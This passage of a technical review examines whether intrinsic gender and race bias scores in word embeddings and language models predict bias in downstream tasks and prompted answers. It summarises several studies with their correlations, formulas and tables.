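The generation measures cover only 12 models because Cao and colleagues left out seven whose pre-training did not suit the task. A correlation is significant at the 5% level if its magnitude is at least about 0.46 with 19 models or 0.58 with 12. Three of the 24 correlations are significant: 0.73, 0.67 and, barely, −0.58. About one in 24 would be significant by chance. The 0.73 is too strong to dismiss as chance, but the calculation assumes that the models are independent. Four are sizes of ALBERT and four are sizes of GPT-2, and the models within each family share much the same training text and design.

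StereoSet did no better. None of its five correlations with stereotypes or regard in generated text was significant. Four were negative, and the fifth, for religion, was 0.10. Yet the classifier that rated stereotypes in the generated text was trained partly on StereoSet, which should have made agreement more likely.

One reason for the weak results was that CEAT measured how strongly groups were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words, while three of the four application measures in the table concern toxicity or hate speech. Cao and colleagues therefore replaced CEAT's word lists with 20 words typical of toxic comments, such as "stupid" and "pathetic", and 20 typical of harmless ones, such as "thank" and "friend". For gender, the correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Of the nine correlations with toxicity and hate speech measures, eight rose and one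 stayed the same, and their average rose from 0.11 to 0.39. Only two of the nine were statistically significant, the 0.91 for gender and a correlation of 0.49 for race in hate speech detection.

The 0.91 comes from about 12 models, so few that one or two extreme ones can produce a high correlation. For gender, CEAT also compared only two groups, men and women. But the general rise in correlations suggests that some of the earlier lack of correlation came from comparing different kinds of bias. Other attempts to align the measures had smaller effects. For example, limiting StereoSet and the regard measure to the same four racial groups raised their correlation from −0.08 to 0.19, still far from significant.

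The application scores also depend on settings other than the model's weights, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. When Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 continue five openings about Islam, a classifier rated 4.6% of the continuations as negative at a temperature of 0.5 and 15.6% at 1.0. The main comparison used fixed settings, so temperature did not add noise to it, but a different temperature might have given different correlations.

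### Intrinsic scores that disagree with one another

In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) examined the intrinsic scores themselves. They drew 20 random subsets from lists of stereotypically male and female professions and scored each subset on the same BERT model with different sentence templates. If two templates measure the same bias, a subset that scores high with one should also score high with the other.

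Scores from supposedly neutral templates often disagreed. When the vector of BERT's start marker represented the sentence, as in SEAT, some correlations between templates were weak or even negative. For example, scores from "There is the nurse" and "The nurse is there" did not correlate strongly, although the sentences contain the same words. Using the vector of the profession word itself gave more consistent results.

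Delobelle and colleagues checked how neutral the templates were by comparing the probabilities that BERT assigned to words in each template's blank. They used relative entropy, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Compared with "This is the ___", the value was 0.05 for "That is the ___" and 0.22 for "The ___ is here", but 1.49 for "The ___ is an engineer". So the neutral templates carry some meaning, though much less than ordinary sentences.

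The team then compared intrinsic scores with application bias across five models, all versions or close relatives of BERT. They tested two applications, predicting occupations from biographies and coreference resolution on WinoBias, and concluded that there was "no tangible evidence" of a relation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias. That conclusion is a little stronger than their results support, because some intrinsic scores, including the version of SEAT that uses word vectors, correlated strongly with bias in the biography task. With only five models, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be significant if each model counts as one data point, so the comparison could neither establish nor rule out a moderate relation.

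A researcher who finds no correlation with one template might find a correlation with another, and has no independent standard for choosing between the templates. Delobelle and colleagues recommended using intrinsic scores based on word probabilities instead of vectors, and also testing the finished application.

### Changing the model before fine-tuning

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning makes applications fairer. Much debiasing work assumes that stereotypes a model learns in pre-training carry over into harmful behaviour on a task after fine-tuning. They called this assumption the bias transfer hypothesis.

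They fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks. One was the task that Prost and colleagues had used, predicting people's occupations from their biographies, but with pronouns and other explicit gender markers removed. For each occupation $y$, the bias score is a ratio of recalls:

$$\text{recall ratio}_y = \frac{\text{recall}_{y,\ \text{she}}}{\text{recall}_{y,\ \text{he}}}$$

A ratio below 1 means the classifier more often misses the occupation of people whose biographies used "she". For the intrinsic score, the team used the log-probability method of Kurita and colleagues and added templates such as "She applied for the position of surgeon".

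The other task was to detect toxic comments in a set of just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Application bias was how often the classifier flagged harmless comments that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim", relative to its overall rate. For the intrinsic score, RoBERTa filled in the blank in sentences about a person from each group, and a second model rated how negative its words were.

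Steed and colleagues altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning in several ways. They added random noise to its table of word vectors, or replaced all its pre-trained weights with random ones. They also applied Sent-debias, a method that estimates a few gender directions $v_1, \ldots, v_k$ and subtracts each vector's components along them:

$$\hat{h} = h - \gamma \sum_{j=1}^{k} (h \cdot v_j)\, v_j$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes the gender components, while $\gamma = 50$ reverses their direction and makes them 49 times as large.

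None of this changed the occupation classifier's bias much. At every strength of debiasing, the classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise surgeons whose biographies used "he" as those whose biographies used "she". With $\gamma = 50$, the occupations' bias scores had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the unaltered model. Even without any pre-training, the correlation was 0.93, although accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%. The network without pre-training had seen no other text, so it must have learned its stereotypes from the biographies.

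Adding noise or skipping pre-training did slightly reduce the typical bias in toxicity classification. But the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing the word "gay", did not shrink and in some cases grew.

### The role of the fine-tuning data

In the unaltered RoBERTa, the intrinsic and application scores did have a within-model correlation, of 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. Steed and colleagues suspected that both scores reflected the same stereotypes in the two sets of training text, and tested this with a regression:

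$$\log(\text{recall ratio}_{m,y}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, \text{intrinsic}_{m,y,s} + \beta_2\, \text{share}_y + f_s + c_m$$

Here $m$ is a model version, $s$ is a template, and $\text{share}_y$ is the proportion of biographies in occupation $y$ that used "she". The terms $f_s$ and $c_m$ account for general differences between templates and between model versions. If pre-training were the main source of bias, $\beta_1$ should be large even when the regression controls for the fine-tuning data.

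The fine-tuning data had a larger effect than the intrinsic score. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the recall ratio. Debiasing reduced the intrinsic score for nurses by 0.3, and a reduction of that size was associated with a change of only 0.5% in the recall ratio. The intrinsic score mattered more for toxicity than for biographies. An increase of one standard deviation in negative associations came with a 3.7% rise in false positives, compared with 6.3% for a 10% increase in toxic mentions of the term.

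The regression may understate the influence of pre-training. The share of "she" biographies is an exact count, while the intrinsic score contains measurement error. When two predictors are related and only one is noisy, a regression tends to underestimate the noisy one's effect and attribute some of it to the other. This problem doesn't affect the direct interventions, which are the stronger evidence.

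Changing the fine-tuning data didn't reliably reduce bias either. Steed and colleagues balanced the number of men's and women's biographies within each occupation, but the bias scores hardly changed. They also removed every mention of the identity terms from the toxicity data. The pre-trained RoBERTa's biases after this change still had a correlation of 0.93 with its original ones, compared with 0.09 for a RoBERTa without pre-training. The pre-trained model also classified the single word "gay" as toxic. It had seen no labelled example with that word, so the association must have come from pre-training. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model new biases, but it doesn't necessarily remove existing ones.

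In *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues criticised the use of a log-probability score to evaluate Sent-debias. Sent-debias adjusts a model's final vectors, whereas the score depends on associations formed in the inner layers. The method can therefore lower the score by neutralising words such as "he" and "she" while leaving stereotypes about occupations intact. They found that in BERT, Sent-debias improved the log-probability score but worsened the SEAT score. Context-debias, which retrains the model to separate stereotyped words from gendered ones, improved the SEAT score but worsened the log-probability score.

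This weakens the evidence from one of the interventions in the earlier study, because a lower score did not prove that the stereotype was gone. But Tokpo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about applications. They tested Sent-debias, Context-debias and pre-training on gender-swapped text, and none of them alone consistently changed bias in occupation prediction or toxicity detection.

### Mitigation that survived another round of training

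*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* debiased the model before it had learned any task. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) debiased a model during a first round of fine-tuning on labelled data. They then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the model on another data set without further mitigation.

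They used two methods in the first round. One penalises the classifier for relying on certain words. For each listed word $w$ in a text $x$, such as "Muslim", the program measures the importance $\phi(w, x)$, the change in the prediction when it removes the word. Training then minimises

$$\text{classification loss} + \alpha \sum_{w} \phi(w, x)^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The other method, adversarial training, adds a second classifier that tries to guess an attribute such as gender from the model's vectors, while the main network learns to make that guess fail.

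The table shows the bias after the second round for four pairs of data sets, and lower numbers are better. For hate speech, the score is the sum of the absolute differences between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate on a set of template sentences. For toxicity, it is the percentage of tweets in African American English that the classifier flagged, and for coreference, it is the gap in F1 points on WinoBias.

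| First data set and second | Fine-tuning on the second only | Both, no mitigation | Both, mitigation in the first round | Mitigation on the second task itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech: Stormfront forum, then Gab posts | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Hate speech: Gab posts, then Stormfront forum | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Toxicity: one set of tweets, then another | 21.2 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 22.5 |
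| Biographies, then coreference | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | not reported |

In every row, mitigation in the first round gave a lower score than the same two rounds without it. Jin and colleagues concluded that mitigation carries over, which seems right, but the effect is modest. For hate speech, most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came from the additional training data, which lowered the score from 20.0 to 14.0 without any mitigation. In several cases, the remaining differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Mitigation on the second task itself worked much better for hate speech, but not for the tweets.

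The coreference result is the closest to the experiments on static embeddings, and it is an exception. Training the model on biographies before coreference widened the WinoBias gap, and mitigation removed only about half of the increase, so a developer would have had a less biased system by skipping the biographies. When the team tried to mitigate three kinds of bias at once, one version of the method failed to produce a usable coreference system in five of six runs.

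Jin and colleagues also looked at why the effect lasts. After mitigation, the importance of the identity terms and its gradient, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights would affect that importance, were both lower. The second round was therefore less likely to restore the old reliance on those words. Freezing the weights to protect the mitigation reduced bias in one of the three transfers they tested but increased it in the other two, perhaps because a frozen network could not adapt properly to the new task.

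### Measuring how easily gender can be extracted

The usual procedure is to reduce a model's intrinsic bias and check whether the application's bias changes. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, did the reverse. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on ordinary or debiased task data and measured the application's bias. They then examined the fine-tuned model's internal vectors with CEAT and by testing how easily a classifier could learn gender from them.

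Accuracy alone is a poor measure of this, because a classifier with enough examples may memorise them. The method, minimum description length probing, also takes into account how many examples the classifier needs. It treats the task as one of sending a list of gender labels in as few bits as possible to someone who already has the vectors:

1. Divide the $n$ labelled examples into blocks. Send the labels of the first block without any prediction, at a cost of one bit per label when there are two genders.
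2. Train a classifier on the examples sent so far, and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the classifier gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident, correct predictions are cheap.
3. Retrain on the larger set and repeat until all the labels are sent.

The score, called compression, compares the total with the cost of sending every label without predictions:

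$$\text{compression} = \frac{n \log_2 C}{\text{total bits sent}}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, here two. Suppose there are 1,000 biographies and the first block has 100. If the classifiers give every later label a probability of 0.9, those 900 labels cost about 137 bits. The total is 237 bits and the compression is 4.2. If the probability is only 0.6, the total is about 763 bits and the compression 1.3. Higher compression means that gender is easier to extract.

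For occupation prediction, the method extracts the gender of the person in the biography. For coreference, it extracts a profession's stereotypical gender from the vector of the profession word in a WinoBias sentence, with the pronoun hidden. The researchers also retrained only the final classification layer on the original, biased data to see whether the bias returned. In the table, application bias for occupation prediction is the correlation between each occupation's recall gap and its share of women, and for coreference it is the WinoBias gap in F1 points.

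| Task | Change to the fine-tuning data | Compression | Application bias | Bias after retraining the final layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occupation | none | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Occupation | repeat biographies of the rarer gender | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Occupation | drop biographies of the commoner gender | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Occupation | remove names and gendered words | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
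| Coreference | none | 1.98 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
| Coreference | replace names with placeholders | 2.07 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Coreference | add gender-swapped copies | 1.50 | 2.30 | 3.67 |
| Coreference | both | 1.54 | 2.42 | 2.86 |

In coreference, systems with lower compression had smaller gaps. Across the fine-tuned models, compression accounted for 82% of the variance in the WinoBias gap, a correlation of about 0.91. CEAT accounted for 25%, and for less than 1% after the retraining. However, these figures largely reflect the difference between models trained with gender-swapped copies, which have low compression and small gaps, and the other models, which have higher compression and larger gaps. Few models fall in between, so even across many runs, a high correlation is weaker evidence than it would be if the models covered the whole range evenly.

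In occupation prediction, by contrast, removing biographies from the training data more than halved the application's bias but hardly lowered compression. When Orgad and colleagues retrained the final layer, the bias returned almost to its original level. They call this superficial debiasing, because the final layer had learned to make fairer predictions from vectors that still contained the gender information. When they trained only a classification layer on an untouched RoBERTa with the reduced data, the bias score was just 0.15. Compression was weakly related to application bias before the retraining and, for most measures, more strongly related afterward. The share of variance it explained in the total size of the recall gaps rose from 5% to 45%. CEAT never explained more than 8% of the variance on this task.

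Orgad and colleagues point out that compression had an advantage over CEAT in this comparison, because they calculated it on the same texts as the application's bias, while CEAT used word lists and sentences unrelated to the tasks. Compression also measures how easily gender can be extracted, which is different from measuring stereotypes. A model needs gender information to understand "she", and removing names and gendered words made gender much harder to extract without changing the application's bias score much.

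Later work supports the distinction between information and behaviour. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) applied the same probing method to several BERT-type models. Some debiasing methods reduced the bias in the models' word probabilities but made gender easier to extract from their vectors. A developer who checked only the probabilities would overestimate what these methods had removed.

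### Why the results conflict

The studies asked similar questions, but they varied different things and took their measurements at different stages.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Stage of the intrinsic measurement | One data point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cao and colleagues | the pre-trained model | before fine-tuning | a model |
| Delobelle and colleagues, application tests | the pre-trained model | before fine-tuning | a model |
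| Steed and colleagues | RoBERTa's weights and the fine-tuning data | mainly before fine-tuning | an occupation or identity term |
| Jin and colleagues | mitigation in an earlier round of fine-tuning | no correlation with an intrinsic score | a fine-tuned model |
| Orgad and colleagues | the fine-tuning data | after fine-tuning | a fine-tuned model |

Some of the results seem to contradict each other only because they compare different things. The correlation of 0.43 is across occupations within one model, so it doesn't conflict with the weak correlations across models.

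The timing of the measurement matters because fine-tuning can increase or decrease a model's gender information. In the occupation experiment, compression fell from 10.12 in the pre-trained RoBERTa to 4.12 after ordinary fine-tuning. In the coreference experiment, it rose from 0.96 to 1.98. A value of 0.96 means that predicting the stereotypes from the vectors was no better than sending the labels directly, so most of the stereotype information that the probe could use appeared during fine-tuning. An intrinsic score taken before fine-tuning could hardly predict that information.

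The interventions also differed in strength and kind. Sent-debias alters vectors along a few directions, and later training can work around that. Jin and colleagues' mitigation changed how the entire network used identity terms to make decisions, and the next task was often similar, such as hate speech detection on another data set. In the transfer from biographies to coreference, where the tasks were less closely related, the benefit did not offset the bias that the first task had added. Steed and colleagues saw no conflict with this work, since both studies found that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pre-training.

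### How well the forecast held up

For applications built by fine-tuning, the forecast was largely correct about scores derived from WEAT. In the 19-model comparison, CEAT with its original word lists did not correlate significantly with the bias of the fine-tuned classifiers. It also did poorly when Orgad and colleagues measured it after fine-tuning, on the vectors the application used, so changes during fine-tuning can't be the only reason CEAT failed.

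The reasoning behind the forecast held up less well than the forecast itself. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had argued that additional layers and settings would not create a correlation that was absent in simpler models. But the main difficulty in these studies was the fine-tuning data, not the number of layers, because the data can introduce its own stereotypes. The forecast also does not hold for every intrinsic measure, since compression, which Goldfarb-Tarrant later recommended, closely tracked bias in coreference.

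The evidence is weaker for models that generate text without fine-tuning. Only Cao and colleagues tested this use, and they found the correlation of 0.91 for gender and toxicity in about 12 models. It may not hold in a larger sample, but it is the opposite of what the forecast implied. Prompted large language models are also used without fine-tuning on labelled data that could override their existing associations, so the results for fine-tuned classifiers are a poor guide to them.

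## 2024: the static-embedding result retested with matched word lists

In 2024 Katô and Miyao repeated the English part of the 2021 experiment, but made both bias scores measure the same stereotype. In coreference resolution, WEAT scores then correlated with the WinoBias gap at 0.83 to 0.91, compared with close to zero using the original word lists. In hate speech detection, the correlations were weak with either kind of list. The negative result for static embeddings therefore depends on the task and on the words in the test.

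### Two different stereotypes about gender

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had treated WinoBias as a close match to the WEAT tests. Katô and Miyao objected that WinoBias is about occupations, while WEAT 7 is about school subjects. Even the career list in WEAT 6 has only one clear job title, "executive". An embedding could encode a strong stereotype about school subjects and a weak one about jobs. If the two scores don't correlate, that may be because they measure different stereotypes, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether intrinsic scores can predict an application's bias.

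Scores can differ even between lists meant to measure the same thing, as van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues found in *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), a replication of an earlier study. They took lists that different papers had used to represent women and measured how close each was to "unpleasantness" in word2vec embeddings. The distance varied greatly between lists.

Before changing the word lists, the two researchers had tried a different intrinsic score. In *単語埋め込みのバイアス評価における RNSBとWinoBiasとの相関関係の分析* (2023), they made 17 word2vec embeddings and kept the original WEAT lists. WEAT's correlations with WinoBias ranged from 0.05 to 0.34, too low to be significant with 17 data points. They also tested Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), which trains a small classifier to tell one pair of word lists apart and then applies it to the other pair. They expected RNSB to predict application bias better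 because it trains a model, as an application does, but its correlations with WinoBias were negative, between −0.31 and −0.64.

The likely reason was that RNSB measured only the distance from neutrality. If debiasing goes too far and reverses a stereotype, WEAT becomes negative, but the original RNSB rises again. For the 2024 study, Katô and Miyao gave RNSB a sign:

$$\text{RNSB} = \frac{\bar f(T_2) - \bar f(T_1)}{\bar f(T_1) + \bar f(T_2)}$$

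For WinoBias, $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the stereotypically male and female jobs, and $\bar f$ is the classifier's average probability of labeling the jobs in a group as female. Averages of 0.4 for the male jobs and 0.6 for the female jobs give a score of 0.2, and the reverse gives −0.2.

### Taking the words from the application test

WinoBias sentences use 40 occupations, according to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing*, so matching the word lists to them was easy. Katô and Miyao used the stereotypically male and female occupations as target words, with "he" and "him" as one attribute list and "she" and "her" as the other.

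Hate speech detection has no such ready-made lists, so they looked for words that are typical of each kind of tweet. For a word $w$ and a label $l$, such as "hate speech", they computed the pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(l, w) = \log_2 \frac{\theta_{l,w}}{\sum_{l'} \mu_{l'}\, \theta_{l',w}}$$

Here $\theta_{l,w}$ is the estimated share of $w$ among all the words in tweets with label $l$, and $\mu_{l}$ is the share of tweets with that label. Suppose a fifth of the tweets are hateful, and a word makes up 0.30% of the words in those tweets and 0.05% of the words in the others. Its weighted average share is 0.10%, so it is three times as common in hateful tweets as on average, and its PMI is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58.

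Katô and Miyao ignored words that occurred in fewer than ten tweets, then chose by hand from the words with the highest PMI. The gender test compares words such as "he", "king" and "husband" with "she", "queen" and "wife". Its hateful words include "evil", "idiot" and "stupid", and its harmless ones include "thanks", "national" and a dash.

They also added a test for race. A program that estimates a text's dialect sorted the tweets into white-sounding and African-American-sounding groups, and they measured the application's bias as the difference in the detector's performance between the two groups. The word lists contrasted "easter", "photos" and "weeks" with "ain't", "bruh" and "mama", and the harmless words included "gemini" and "virgo".

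### Forty-five levels of bias

Like Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, Katô and Miyao changed the bias of their embeddings with dataset balancing and Attract-Repel, but they varied the strength of each method systematically:

- For dataset balancing, they kept each stereotypical sentence with a probability of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. They did the same with anti-stereotypical sentences, which made 20 embeddings in all.
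- For Attract-Repel, they combined two values for each of the two margins with three strengths of the penalty for moving a vector. They ran each of the 12 combinations in both directions, which made 24 embeddings.
- They also included the unmodified embedding.

They made one such set of 45 for the WinoBias lists and another for the original WEAT lists, and did this with both word2vec and fastText. The coreference systems and hate speech detectors had the same design as in 2021 and again used frozen vectors.

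### Coreference: a strong correlation with matched lists

The table shows Spearman correlations with the WinoBias gap. Each range covers the gaps in precision, recall and F1, and the ranges in the last column also cover all three original tests.

| Embedding and type of sentence | WEAT, matched lists | RNSB, matched lists | WEAT, original lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec, situation decides | 0.83 to 0.84 | 0.56 to 0.58 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
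| word2vec, grammar decides | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.09 |
| fastText, situation decides | 0.91 | 0.66 to 0.67 | −0.12 to −0.08 |
| fastText, grammar decides | 0.88 to 0.89 | 0.57 to 0.58 | −0.22 to −0.17 |

All the correlations with matched lists were highly significant (p = 0.0002), but none of the correlations between WinoBias and WEAT with the original lists was. RNSB did worse than WEAT, and embeddings with similar RNSB scores could have very different WinoBias gaps. With the matched lists, RNSB's classifier had only four words to learn from: "he", "him", "she" and "her".

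The last column also contradicts part of the 2021 study, which found a moderate positive correlation for word2vec with the original lists. Katô and Miyao found none, although they had more than twice as many embeddings. Several differences between the experiments might explain this. For instance, Katô and Miyao used seven times as much Wikipedia text and made shorter lists of words to move. They added only the ten nearest neighbours of each WEAT word, because adding 100, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had done, put words such as "girly" in the male list. The longer lists may have included more job titles, in which case the 2021 experiment would have changed some associations that matter in WinoBias.

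### Hate speech: weak correlations, but in the expected direction

In hate speech detection, matched lists made much less difference. These are the correlations between WEAT with the matched lists and each gap:

| Gap | Gender, word2vec | Gender, fastText | Race, word2vec | Race, fastText |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Recall | 0.33 | 0.21 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
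| F1 | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.23 |

Only the 0.33 correlation is significant, and one significant result among twelve is not surprising. For gender with fastText, the original lists even gave slightly stronger correlations than the matched ones.

Katô and Miyao had predicted the signs of the correlations. If an embedding associates men more strongly with hateful words, the detector should flag more of the tweets aimed at men. It should catch more of the real abuse, which raises recall for men, but also flag more harmless tweets, which lowers precision. So the correlation should be positive for the recall gap and negative for the precision gap. For race, the signs should be reversed, because that test pairs the first group, white-sounding words, with harmless words. For both gender and race, F1 should change little, because the effects on recall and precision partly cancel.

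They concluded that the results did not match these expectations well, because the correlations were small. But all eight correlations for precision and recall have the predicted sign. The eight aren't independent, since precision and recall tend to move in opposite directions and both kinds of embedding were trained on the same tweets. Still, the pattern fits a weak real relation better than no relation, though one that weak would be of little use for prediction.

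They hypothesize that the tasks differ because WinoBias and WEAT both depend on particular pairs of words, while hate speech detection depends on the whole message. To solve a WinoBias sentence, a system has to link "he" to either "physician" or "secretary", and WEAT compares the same associations. A hate speech detector has to consider the whole tweet, because "I hate Mondays" contains a word from the hateful list but is harmless, and a tweet can be abusive without using any listed word. The detector also learns from about 76,000 labelled tweets, which can teach it how such words are used in context.

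The hypothesis is plausible, but Katô and Miyao say they could not show why the tasks differ. The quality of the word lists may also explain the difference. The WinoBias lists contain exactly the words the test uses, but a dash and two star signs represent harmlessness poorly. Noisy lists make the WEAT score less reliable, which weakens any correlation. In a later study by Sun and colleagues, some embedding scores did predict missed attacks on women, which also suggests that better-chosen words might help.

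### What remains of the argument about larger models

The first premise of the argument from static embeddings to larger models is that the two kinds of score do not reliably correlate. This is still true for WEAT with its standard lists, and for hate speech detection, but it is false for coreference resolution when WEAT uses the occupations in the test. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect that well-matched scores will not correlate in larger models.

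The mismatch also occurs outside static embeddings. Cao and colleagues had found that matching the word lists had a similar effect in contextual models. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes conflicting findings on language models to mismatched metrics, and uses the same kind of score before and after adaptation.

With matched lists, the correlations for fastText were about as strong as those for word2vec, which counts against word pieces as the cause of the missing correlation in 2021. Word pieces could still have had some effect on dataset balancing, because the correlations pool embeddings from both methods. If the 20 embeddings made by dataset balancing all fell in the middle of the range, their order could be random and the overall Spearman correlation could still be about 0.91, provided the other 25 were in perfect order. That arrangement would be very unlikely, so mismatched lists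 are the better explanation for most of the earlier weakness.

### How much of the correlation comes from the intervention

When Katô and Miyao changed the word lists, they also changed which words the debiasing methods acted on, because those words came from an expanded version of each list. With the matched lists, Attract-Repel moved words such as "physician" and "secretary" directly towards or away from "he" and "she". WEAT then measured those distances, and the coreference system used the same vectors to process sentences about physicians and secretaries. With the original lists, Attract-Repel moved words such as "algebra" and "poetry", which have little to do with WinoBias. The WinoBias gap may have stayed unrelated to WEAT with those lists because debiasing hardly changed job stereotypes in a systematic way.

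The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of measuring the right words from the effect of moving them. To separate the two, researchers could move the occupations and measure bias with the original WEAT lists, then move the WEAT words and measure bias with the occupations. They could also compare embeddings whose bias differs for ordinary reasons, such as different training text. Deliberately moving the tested words probably creates a wider range of relevant bias than a developer would find among ready-made embeddings, which makes a correlation easier to detect.

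The intervention is an advantage, however, for testing cause and effect. The coreference systems all learned from the same labelled text, so the embeddings are the main difference between them. When Katô and Miyao changed the associations between occupations and pronouns, the systems' bias changed in the same direction. That is good evidence for the causal link that research on debiasing had assumed. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) gives related evidence from a coreference system that used static and contextual vectors together. Debiasing only the static vectors was enough to reduce the system's bias on WinoBias.

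### The bias left at a WEAT score of zero

Two highly correlated scores need not reach zero together. In Katô and Miyao's experiment, a word2vec embedding with a WEAT score of zero still produced a WinoBias gap of about 0.1 in F1. A developer who relied on WEAT would have declared this embedding neutral. Katô and Miyao therefore warn against using WEAT in place of WinoBias, even with matched lists.

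The remaining gap probably comes at least partly from the labelled text used to train the coreference system. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* reports that this text uses male pronouns for 80% of entities. A system can learn from such text which occupations go with which pronoun, and this could create a gap. A general preference for "he" would not create one by itself, because "he" appears in both the stereotypical and the anti-stereotypical sentences. The results of Zhao and colleagues fit the explanation that the training text contributes, since debiased vectors alone had not closed the gap in their system.

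Building matched lists also requires knowing the application in advance. Katô and Miyao needed the WinoBias occupations for one test and thousands of labelled tweets for the other, and a developer who has such data can usually test the application itself. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025), which cites their work, still concludes that intrinsic scores are not enough to understand how bias will appear in a model's output.

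Katô and Miyao call their study a cautionary tale about how "a small difference in an experiment setting results in opposite conclusions". They add that their results cannot be applied directly to large language models.

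## 2023 to 2026: whether associations in large language models carry into answers and decisions

Developers usually adapt a large language model by writing a prompt, so the weights that hold its associations also produce its answers. Since 2023 several studies have tested whether stereotypes carry over into those answers and into decisions. They often do within a single model, where the occupations it links to men in plain text are mostly the ones it links to men when it answers questions. Yet a 2026 study of eight newer models found strong associations between surnames and social class that made almost no difference to decisions. These results are compatible because the studies set different tasks and measured different correlations.

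A 2023 study of summarisation by Ladhak and coauthors gave an early hint that models which write text might differ from classifiers. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the studies that found a stronger relation between a model's bias and bias on a task. The 2023 study concerned bias that persists through fine-tuning, and used prompts only to reveal it. It did not show what happens when a model is adapted to a task by prompting alone.

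### The same test before and after prompting

A team at Apple studied that question in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) and in a longer version a year later, *Bias after Prompting*. Both papers use the same bias score before and after prompting.

They tested each model on WinoBias sentences in two ways. In the intrinsic test, the model continued plain text. In the prompted test, it answered a multiple-choice question about who the pronoun referred to, with the two occupations and "Unknown" as options in random order. A zero-shot prompt contained only the question, while a few-shot prompt first showed solved examples, usually three.

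The score for each of 40 occupations is the rate at which the model chooses it when the sentence has a male pronoun, minus the rate when the pronoun is female. If a model picks "nurse" in 20% of the sentences with a male pronoun and 65% of those with a female one, the score for "nurse" is −45 points. An unbiased model would score zero for every occupation, since each sentence comes in both versions. A model's average bias is the mean of its 40 scores, ignoring their signs.

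| Model | Average bias, plain text | Average bias, few-shot prompt | Correlation across occupations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 25.7 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 11.2 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 27.1 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 29.2 | 0.98 |

With zero-shot prompts, the correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98. The zero-shot averages are less reliable because both papers give identical figures for Llama 3 8B and Mistral in all eight columns, almost certainly through a copying error. The later paper also gives Llama 3 8B's average as 26.95 in its text but 27.79 in its table, so the incorrect row may be Llama's.

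The published p-values, some below $10^{-80}$, overstate the certainty. The team repeated the prompted test with five random seeds and counted 200 data points per model, but the intrinsic score is the same for every seed, so only about 40 are independent. The correlations are still very strong. With 40 points, a correlation of 0.94 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.89 to 0.97.

A more important limit is how similar the two tests are. They use the same sentences, occupations and model weights, and both require the model to connect a pronoun with a job. The result shows that a model's gender stereotypes about jobs hold steady when the format of the question changes, but these two formats differ much less than a word-list test differs from a hate speech detector.

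The correlation also doesn't reflect the size of the bias. If a prompt halved every occupation's score, the correlation would be exactly 1, even though half of the bias was gone. In Llama 3 70B, a zero-shot prompt cut the average bias from 22.0 to 9.9 points, and the correlation was 0.94. Most of the remaining bias was in sentences where only the situation shows who the pronoun refers to. The average bias was 17.1 points in those sentences, compared with 2.7 in sentences where the grammar shows it.

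### What a prompt can change

Mackraz and colleagues tested whether prompts could reduce or increase the models' bias. They told Llama 3 8B to promote gender equality and showed it examples that went against stereotypes, which lowered its average few-shot bias from 25.7 to 23.2 points. When they asked for answers that embrace "misogyny and gender bias" and showed stereotypical examples, it rose to 31.1. The correlation with the intrinsic scores was at least 0.97 each time, and it stayed at or above 0.92 in every model given such instructions. The instructions changed the amount of bias somewhat but left the occupations, ranked by bias, in nearly the same order.

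More examples helped a little. *Bias after Prompting* tested Llama 3 8B with 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes, most of them about the occupations with the largest bias. The average fell to 15.1 points, with a correlation of 0.91. Asking the model to review its own answers for stereotypes did not help.

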